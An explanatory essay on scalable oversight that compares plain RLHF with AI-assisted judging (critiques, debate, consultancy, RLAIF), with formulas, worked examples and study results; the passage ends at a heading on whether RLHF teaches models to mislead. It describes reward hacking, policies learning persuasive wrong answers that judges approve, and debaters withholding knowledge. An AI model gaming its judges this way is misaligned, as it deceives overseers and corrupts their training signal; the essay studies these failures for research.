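# When AI-Assisted Oversight Outperforms Plain RLHF

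## Plain RLHF, AI assistance and how the two are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for goals such as helpfulness or clear explanation, which nobody can write down as a formula but people can often recognise in an answer. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training language models. In plain RLHF, the evaluator, whom researchers usually call the judge, sees only the task and the model's output. This works less well as outputs become harder to judge. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for ways around this problem, and many of their proposals give the judge help from another AI system before the verdict, such as a list of possible mistakes or an argument between two models. This help takes computing power and the judge's time,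 so it is worthwhile only if it improves the judgements and, in the end, the models trained on them.

### The RLHF loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers take a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. Third, the original model, now called the policy, generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. The reward model stands in for human judges because, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike,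 Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out, reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

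If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure. To fit the scores, developers compute a loss for each recorded choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss.

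The judges' errors enter through those recorded choices, and shared biases do much more harm than scattered carelessness. Suppose answer A is right and answer B is wrong but confidently written. If judges make scattered mistakes but still pick A in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The mistakes shrink the reward for being right but don't reverse it. If B's confident tone leads judges to pick B in 70% of comparisons, the difference becomes about 0.85 in B's favour, and the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher reward. Human judges do share biases. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several that probably affect ratings, including a preference for answers that agree with the rater's own views and a habit of favouring longer answers when the rater is tired or finds the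 content hard to check.

The last step of the loop then makes matters worse, because it searches for whatever scores well. Developers restrain the search with a penalty:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift counts. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the score, but does not correct them. Lambert writes that in an over-optimised run, the reward typically keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting because the policy does get better at the measured objective, but the measure itself is flawed. Researchers call the result reward hacking, or judge hacking when the policy gains the approval of a particular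 judge in this way. It is the main worry about plain RLHF on hard tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) raises the concern that once people can no longer evaluate what a model does, their feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good.

### What assistance adds to the judge's view

AI assistance keeps most of this loop the same but changes what the judge sees when choosing, in the hope of weakening the shared biases.

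The simplest form of AI assistance is a critique. One model, the proposer, produces the output, and a critic (often a copy of the same model) writes comments on it for the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a critic points to a few lines, the lawyer can decide fairly quickly whether they contain a flaw.

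Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, applies such help repeatedly. Developers first use RLHF to train models on evaluation tasks that people can still judge. Those models help people evaluate the next model, which then helps them evaluate the one after it. The method rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The help can take any form. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the hypothetical example of training a model to follow Wikipedia's style manual, which is more than 50,000 words long. Ordinary raters do not know the manual, but separate assistants could help them by checking quotations, capitalisation and image placement.

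In iterated amplification, introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert divides a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. A book summary could be built this way from chapter summaries, which are built from page summaries. In the original version, the model trains to imitate the combined answers, becomes a better assistant, and the cycle repeats. The assisted human could also supply rewards instead of answers. At the start of training the model replies at random, so the human with assistance does no better than the human alone.

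In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, the judge can usually ask it questions, and no other model argues against it. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and their consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, a later variant, the model argues for whichever answer it would choose itself. This is close to ordinary use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in the judge's position.

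In debate, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, two models argue before a judge and only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The models may defend opposite answers, or one may propose a solution and the other attack it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, set the rewards in the second arrangement by polling the judge eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a milder version in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. A debate that stops after one attack gives the judge the same kind of material as a critique. The critic may have been trained differently, though, and one rewarded for winning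 has an incentive to find fault whether or not there is any.

### Models in the judge's place

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does all the judging. The name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares pairs of answers using written principles and the rest of the loop is unchanged. Much of RLAIF's appeal is its lower price. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, the cheaper labels have more bias, which is the kind of error that can reverse a reward.

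A critic can help either a human or an AI judge reach a verdict, so a developer can add assistance to RLAIF as well as to RLHF. Most recent experiments on assistance use an AI judge that is deliberately weaker than the model whose work it assesses. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge a policy of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash class. Cost and speed are part of the reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study, needed about five million model outputs, far more than a panel of human judges could read. Using a weak model also lets researchers choose the capability gap, the difference in ability between the judge and the model it assesses, which is hard to do with human judges. The arrangement may also turn out to be realistic, since a developer could well use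 last year's model to judge this year's.

Substituting a weak model for a human judge has drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a weak model may reason too poorly to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts very noisy. The main alternative is to keep a capable judge and hide information from it, typically the text that a question is about. That leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but a future gap between people and AI systems is unlikely to consist only of missing information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also gives direct reason to doubt that weak models respond to argument as people do, although the gap between debaters and judges was narrow for some of the models in that study, which may account for part of the result. Even so, if debate failed with a model judge, that would be only weak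 evidence that it would fail with a human one, and success with a model judge would not guarantee success with a human.

### Scoring the comparison

To check whether a judge is right, researchers need an independent source of correct answers. The standard design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. It uses a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without consulting the experts, who only score the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice.

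Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching design for their own experiment by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of experts. Even then, it was hard to ensure that the participants were weaker than the model. On each of the two tasks, one of the five participants beat the model's best result without help, so the researchers left both out of the analysis. Sandwiching also stops working once no experts can outperform the model. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) suggested planting flaws in answers and checking whether the judge finds them, though he cautioned that it is hard to make planted flaws natural.

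The comparison that matters most for RLHF is between an assisted judge and the same judge without assistance. For a model judge, the unassisted baseline is answer-only judging, where the judge sees only the task and the proposed answer. Published baselines do not always match this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had their unassisted judge choose between two given options, while Elasky and colleagues also asked the judge to solve the task from scratch, which they treat as a measure of the task's difficulty.

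Consultancy serves a different purpose, which is to separate the value of hearing an opponent from the value of hearing any argument at all. It can be an easy baseline to beat, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time will mislead some judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that debate's advantage over consultancy may reflect this. A scheme that beats consultancy may therefore still be no better than plain RLHF.

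The third baseline is the AI alone. If the AI's own verdicts are as accurate as those of the person it helps, the person adds expense but no accuracy, and the developer might as well run RLAIF with the AI as judge. Bowman and colleagues compared their human–model pairs with both the model alone and the unaided person. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair outperforms both.

The choice of metric can decide the outcome of all these comparisons. Accuracy, the obvious metric, is the share of verdicts that are right, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose two judges review 100 answers, 80 of which are correct. The first approves everything, so it is 80% accurate even though it catches none of the wrong answers. The second can tell good answers from bad but makes more mistakes overall, so its accuracy is lower.

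| | First judge approves | First judge rejects | Second judge approves | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 80 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 wrong answers | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The first judge is 80% accurate and the second only 75%, but the first would be useless for training because it gives every answer the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. The second judge has the higher macro-F1, which is the plain average of F1 for the correct class and F1 for the wrong class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge puts in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of answers in that class that the judge finds). The first judge gets 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The second gets 0.83 and 0.55, for 0.69. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy in particular tends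 to make judges agree with the proposer.

The Matthews correlation coefficient does a similar job with all four cells of the table. Write TP for correct answers approved, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers approved and FN for correct answers rejected:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The second judge scores 0.42. For the first judge, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues track the coefficient during training and define reward hacking as a fall in it, because it falls both when a judge becomes too lenient and when a judge becomes too harsh.

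These metrics all describe labels, but the purpose of accurate labels is to train a better model, and more accurate labels can fail to produce one. Elasky and colleagues observe that approving a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward, so two judges with the same score may do different amounts of harm. Training also changes the answers the judge has to assess. A judge who does well on a model's ordinary answers may do much worse once the policy has learned which wrong answers the judge approves. Most studies of assistance still measure only the labels because training runs are expensive, so their results are best read as a first check on a scheme.

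Where researchers do train a model, they often report the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is usually the same model trained on true labels, but the floor varies. OpenAI's research on strong models that learn from weaker ones, described in Leike's talk, uses the weak supervisor's own performance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the best accuracy that plain RLAIF reached, so percentages from the two lines of work are not comparable. Their results also show that a large ratio can reflect a small gain. The floor was 72.6% and the ceiling 77.3%, so a debate-trained model at 74.7% recovered 45% of the gap by gaining about two percentage points.

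## When an assisted scheme is no better than plain RLHF

An assisted scheme is no better than plain RLHF when judges' verdicts with help carry no more information about answer quality than the verdicts they would have given alone. In the clearest case, the help changes none of their choices. The preference data are then the same as in plain RLHF, so the reward model and the resulting policy are also the same, and the money spent on the helper is wasted.

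Claude Shannon's information theory gives a way to measure this. Take a set of answers of which half are right, and a judge who errs equally often on the right ones and the wrong ones. If the judge is correct 75% of the time, each verdict supplies about 0.19 bits of information about whether the answer is right, out of a possible 1 bit. At 90%, it supplies about 0.53 bits. (A judge who was always wrong would also supply a full bit, but training takes verdicts at face value, so only information in the right direction counts.)

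On this measure, help can change many verdicts without improving the judge. Suppose a critic corrects the judge on ten answers and misleads the judge on ten others, with right and wrong answers equally common in both groups. The judge's verdicts are then no more informative than before. The result may even be a little worse for training than plain RLHF, because everyone who uses that critic will tend to make the same ten mistakes, and shared mistakes do the most harm.

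### How help comes to add nothing

An assisted scheme is no better than plain RLHF if the judge receives no help. For example, a developer who stops after the first stage of recursive reward modelling has only run plain RLHF. Likewise, if a debate omits the critic's turn, the judge evaluates the answer alone.

Assistance also adds nothing if the helper has no knowledge that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In two of the pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones. It was slightly worse in one pair and 0.7 points better in the other. Debate changed macro-F1 by +1.4 and −0.2 points relative to consultancy in these pairs, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. People also gain little from hearing an argument for what they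 already think. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3% when a consultant argued for their initial view.

A judge can also ignore useful help. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which paid raters checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Some raters saw two AI-written analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, and others saw only a list of search results. Both groups performed much like unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict on the sentence was right or wrong. The researchers suspect that raters skipped the material. The two analyses together were twice as long as any other form of help in the experiment.

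Model judges can also fail to use a criticism because they read it but stop checking the answer for themselves. This happened in the two pairs where debate failed for Elasky and colleagues. In consultancy, these judges had done their own checking in 67–82% of the cases where they reached a correct verdict. With a critic present, they had done so in only 16–31%, and they tended to summarise the criticism. The critics in these pairs also had no advantage over the judges, so the experiment cannot show which problem did more to cancel the benefit of debate.

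Finally, the judge may already avoid the mistakes that assistance could have corrected. The Google DeepMind raters' unassisted accuracy rose with practice from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. Quotations from web pages, which had made raters more accurate in an earlier round, no longer made a measurable difference. A fuller display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the sentences the AI was least sure about. A useful assistant can therefore become harmful even if it stays the same.

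### When the judge always obeys the helper

At the opposite extreme, the judge accepts whatever the helper concludes. The helper's verdicts then become the training signal, and the scheme is RLAIF with a person relaying the labels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of having a human involved.

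Whether RLAIF is better than plain RLHF depends on how accurately the AI judges compared with human raters. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI's verdicts were 87.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, so a rater who copied them would have been more than 12 percentage points more accurate than an unaided beginner. But the developer could have got the same accuracy by using the AI's verdicts directly. A rater who always defers to the AI also can't catch its mistakes.

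*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy can vary when a person follows some but not all of an AI's recommendations. It defines reliance as the share of recommendations the person follows. If the AI is right on 66.7% of yes-or-no questions and reliance is also 66.7%, the accuracy of the final answers can range from 33.3%, when the person overrides only correct recommendations, to 100%, when the person overrides only mistakes. With the same AI, the range narrows to between 56.7% and 76.7% at 90% reliance, and at 100% reliance accuracy equals the AI's.

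A judge can match the critic's accuracy without simply deferring to it. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. Yet these judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct verdicts they reached with a critic present. Their scores were close to the RLAIF limit, but they were more likely to catch a bad criticism than a judge that deferred automatically.

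### The break-even point

Most judges neither ignore the helper completely nor always obey it. For these judges, a short formula shows whether help raises accuracy. Let c be the critic's accuracy, meaning the share of answers on which it reaches the right verdict. Let a be the judge's accuracy on the answers where the critic is right, and b the judge's accuracy where the critic is wrong. Then:

assisted accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·b

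Call the judge's unaided accuracy h. As long as a is greater than b, help raises accuracy when:

c > (h − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a judge is 75% accurate alone (h), 90% accurate when the critic is right (a) and 50% accurate when the critic is wrong (b). The break-even point for the critic's accuracy is (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 62.5%. A critic that is right 60% of the time lowers the judge's accuracy to 74%, while one that is right 70% of the time raises it to 78%. Both critics are less accurate than the judge alone, but the second still helps because the judge rejects some of its mistakes while accepting most of its good points. If the judge always follows the critic, a is 1 and b is 0, so the break-even point is h and the critic helps only if it is more accurate than the judge alone.

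The same calculation works for real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. These rates imply that advice raised people's accuracy from about 69% to 74%, which is still lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

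| | c | a | b | h | Break-even c | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| AI advice, ten datasets pooled | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Fact-checkers with web evidence only | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from the Google DeepMind experiment and covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict, whose accuracy is c. The break-even point is very low because this help did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Other raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to 86% on the sentences the AI got right but fell below the unaided level on those it got wrong, and overall they did not do significantly better than unaided raters. The two effects would cancel exactly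 if b were about 0.44.

The break-even point therefore depends on the critic as well as the judge, because a and b change with the critic and how it presents its case. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, with help from a consultant. When the consultants were people, most of them experienced debaters, they fooled the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer, so b was 0.60. When the consultant was GPT-4, b was 0.87 and a was only 0.74. Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because it lied badly. When a is smaller than b, the inequality above reverses. A developer who replaces a clumsy critic with a more capable one may therefore raise c but also lower b.

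These sessions also show that c can understate what a helper contributes. The consultants' positions were no more reliable than chance, and the judges began with almost no idea of the answer. But the judges reached 74% accuracy with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4. The consultants could quote from the story, and the judges could use the quotations whichever side the consultant had taken.

Accuracy can overstate how good a lenient judge is, so it is safer to calculate the formula separately for right and wrong answers. Either way, measuring a, b and c requires knowing the correct verdicts. On the tasks where developers most want assistance, they would have to use figures from easier tasks and hope they still held.

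### Young's theorem on shared knowledge

The break-even formula takes the critic's ability as given. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, tries to derive the value of debate from what the models know. The paper compares a debate between two models with a single model trained by RLAIF on written principles, not with plain RLHF.

Young represents each answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each model can reach only a subspace, which represents what it knows. An arrow of length 1 represents the principles, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. The best score a single model can achieve, K, is the length of the arrow's projection onto that model's subspace. If K is 1, the model's knowledge covers everything the principles reward.

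A second model may know some of what the first one lacks. Young calls the value of this extra knowledge private information, η, and measures it as the length of the arrow's shadow on the directions that only the second model adds. These directions are at right angles to the first model's subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the best score for the two models together as √(K² + η²). If K belongs to the better model, then:

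debate advantage = √(K² + η²) − K

If the better model scores 0.9 alone and the other adds private information of 0.1, debate raises the score by only about 0.0055. If both values are 0.707, debate raises the score by about 0.293, from 0.707 to 1. Young builds this second case from two models that share one kind of knowledge and each have a private kind. The principles give equal weight to the two private kinds and none to the shared kind.

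If the models have identical knowledge, η is zero and debate has no advantage. The original debate proposal recommended using the same model for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, but in Young's framework that choice removes any reason to hold the debate. When the models differ slightly, the gain is roughly η²/2K, so halving the private information cuts the gain to about a quarter. Debate is not worth running if it takes more resources than this gain justifies.

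The formula gives a smooth crossover from small gains to large ones, rather than the phase transition Young describes. With K fixed at 0.5, debate's advantage is about 0.01 when η is 0.1, 0.08 when η is 0.3, 0.21 when η is 0.5 and 0.36 when η is 0.7. The advantage grows faster as η increases. No score in this framework can exceed 1, so the advantage cannot grow without bound as the two models' knowledge becomes completely different, although Young writes that it does.

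Another result in the paper does have a sharp threshold, for questions whose best answer combines something only one model knows with something only the other knows. Each debater can contribute its private knowledge or play safe, and λ is the strength of the incentive to win. Young shows that in some of these games, the debaters reach the best combined answer when λ is below a threshold but not when it is above. The threshold is the gap between the best combined score and the best score the models can reach without coordinating. If these are 1 and 0.707, the threshold is 0.293. Above it, a debater gains more by withholding what it knows than by contributing to a better answer that its opponent might win with. Young proves only that such games exist, so we don't know how often real debates resemble them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about debate rewards in which one side's gain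 is always the other's loss.

### What the theorem assumes

Young's formula follows correctly from its premises, but three of those premises limit what it can tell a developer.

The score has to be linear, so that partial merits add up. Young accepts that real principles do not work this way. If a rule requires an answer to be helpful, harmless and honest, an answer that fails one condition may be worthless however well it meets the others. Maths is an even clearer case, since two half-right solutions do not usually combine into a correct one. Young defends linearity as an approximation for small changes around a good answer, and argues that the broader point about differing knowledge would hold without it. That seems plausible, but the exact figures do depend on linearity.

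The theorem also assumes that debate pools everything the two models know. It defines the debate score as the best score available to their combined knowledge and calculates the gain from that. It doesn't establish whether two models trying to beat each other would produce the combined answer. In the example with a gain of 0.293, one model argues for half of the best answer and the other for the other half. Neither can represent the whole, so someone still has to put the halves together. Young acknowledges that trained debaters may not find their best strategies and calls the result a ceiling on the value of debate.

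The framework assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, and this is the assumption that matters most for oversight. Such a judge makes no mistakes for a critic to correct. The theorem therefore covers whether a second model makes better answers available, but not whether it helps a fallible judge recognise them. With a fallible judge, debate and RLAIF may lead to different results even when the models share the same knowledge, because RLAIF trains the policy on the judge's mistakes and a critic may prevent some of them. Young suggests that errors in judging are irrelevant in this case because the two methods lead to the same result anyway, but that does not follow unless the judge is perfect.

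Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used one set of weights for both proposer and critic. Read as practical advice, the corollary implies that this setup should produce no gain, yet debate training with their weak judge beat RLAIF by about two percentage points in peak accuracy. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a perfect judge, but it does mean that developers should not rule out self-criticism just because the proposer and critic know the same things.

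### Why self-criticism can help a weaker judge

Suppose a model states that 8,051 is prime, and the judge has a minute to decide whether that is true. Trying divisors one by one would take too long. A second copy of the same model then points out that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The judge can check that multiplication within the minute and reject the answer. The two copies have identical knowledge, but the criticism is still useful because the judge could not have found the factors in time.

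In Shannon's theory, the criticism added no information, because the factors of 8,051 follow from the number itself. The data processing inequality shows that no calculation on a piece of data can increase the information it carries about something else. But Shannon's measure doesn't depend on how hard that information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that does. It defines the usable information in some material as how much the material improves the best predictions an observer can make with a limited set of methods. For an observer who cannot break a code, an encrypted message contains almost no usable information and the decrypted text may contain a great deal, although an observer with unlimited computing power would learn the same from either.

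A criticism can make information usable to a judge, as decryption does for a reader. A helper therefore "knows nothing the judge lacks" only if the judge could have worked out everything it offers, alone and in the time available. By that standard, a copy of the proposer can be a useful critic for a slower or less capable judge, but not for the perfect judge in Young's theorem.

However, usable information is only an upper limit on the benefit. Xu and colleagues assume that the observer makes the best use of extra material and can freely ignore it, so in their theory it never makes predictions worse. Real judges are less reliable. The Google DeepMind raters became less accurate on some sentences after reading the AI's reasoning, even though they were free to ignore it.

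The results from Elasky and colleagues fit this account. In each of their five pairs, the same model acted as both proposer and critic, so the debaters did not differ in knowledge, which is what Young's formula measures. Debate still raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the pairs. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but criticism from two of them did not help, so this advantage was not enough. The three critics that did help were also better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

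## When unaided evaluation stops being good enough

Assistance can only help where plain feedback falls short, and plain feedback can work despite a surprising number of mistakes. The result depends on whether the policy can learn which mistakes the judge makes, so a judge who is wrong 19% of the time may train a bad model even though one who is wrong 40% of the time may train a good one.

### Random and systematic errors

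Researchers distinguish random errors, which are scattered mistakes that only weaken the reward signal, from systematic errors, which are shared biases that can reverse it. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while a systematic error is more likely when the answer has some other feature, such as a particular format. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, apply this distinction to 58 studies of flawed automatic rewards from sources such as answer keys, unit tests and model judges. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may halt or reverse its progress.

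Models can often learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, though, and a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

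Collecting more labels does not remove systematic errors, and adding more judges may not either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges make such similar mistakes that together they count for about two independent votes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a single number, Youden's index, to predict whether training on noisy rewards will succeed:

J = share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

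In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and noise affects only how fast this happens. In their experiments on Python programming with artificial noise, the outcome also switched at J = 0. But the model assumes the judge is equally likely to approve any wrong answer, and real judges find some wrong answers much more convincing than others.

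### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy gives correct answers 50% of the time, plainly wrong answers 45% of the time and persuasively wrong answers 5% of the time. The judge approves 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasively wrong ones. It judges 81% of the answers correctly, and J is fairly high at 0.62.

Now train the policy on the judge's approval, with the KL penalty from the RLHF objective. That objective has a standard solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use:

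new share ∝ old share × e^(approval rate / β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β at 0.2, the three weights are 0.50 × e⁴ = 27.3, 0.45 × e^0.5 = 0.74 and 0.05 × e^4.5 = 4.5. Dividing each by their total gives the second row of the table.

| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Average approval | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 49% | 0.62 |
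| β = 0.2 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 80% | 0.01 |
| β = 0.05 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 84% | −0.10 |
| β = 0.02 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 89% | −0.10 |

At first, training mostly replaces plainly wrong answers with correct ones, as the developer wants. Once the plainly wrong answers are gone, the only way to gain more approval is to replace correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. The judge has not changed, but J has fallen from 0.62 to below zero because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the judge gets wrong. The share of correct answers peaks where J crosses zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a real case in which a model judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers similarly fell, from 68% to 17%, as the models producing them grew stronger.

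A small change in the judge reverses the outcome. If the judge approved 70% of the persuasive answers instead of 90%, its initial accuracy would rise only from 81% to 82%, but with β at 0.05 the policy would end up 99% correct instead of 58%. A much less accurate judge can also train an accurate policy if its errors are random. A judge that approves 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, persuasive or not, is 60% accurate, but at the same β it would produce a policy that is 98% correct, given enough labels to average out the noise.

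Plain feedback fails when the policy can produce some kind of wrong answer that the judge approves more often than correct ones, so no single level of judge accuracy marks the point of failure. AI assistance can prevent this failure by making those persuasive wrong answers less convincing than correct ones. Catching additional obvious errors adds little, because training removes those anyway.

The policy also has to find the judge's weak spot. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested this by planting errors in an automatic checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that got wrong answers accepted only half the time. Natural errors can be harmless too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete unit tests let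 some faulty programs through, but the share of faulty programs that earned rewards did not grow during training in any of three model families.

### Errors that helping the judge cannot fix

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

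They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

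Random noise alone cannot explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores would then also select for lucky noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, and half as fast if the true score and the noise had equal variances. But it would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's failures on answers unlike those in its training data.

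Assistance could not have prevented this decline, because the gold labels were correct by definition. The proxy's errors came from learning from a limited number of those labels. Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, do not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them.

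More labels help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the theoretical limit on improvement by about 41%. The same formula fitted well when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

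As long as experts can still judge the outputs reliably, a developer may gain more from asking them for new feedback during training than from giving them an AI assistant. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, using a much stronger model in place of a human expert. Training on a weak grader's rewards recovered only 8% of the improvement that the expert's own scores could produce. Retraining the grader on the expert's comments about the small model's latest stories raised this to about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than training directly on the expert's scores needed.

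### Can RLHF teach a model to mislead people?

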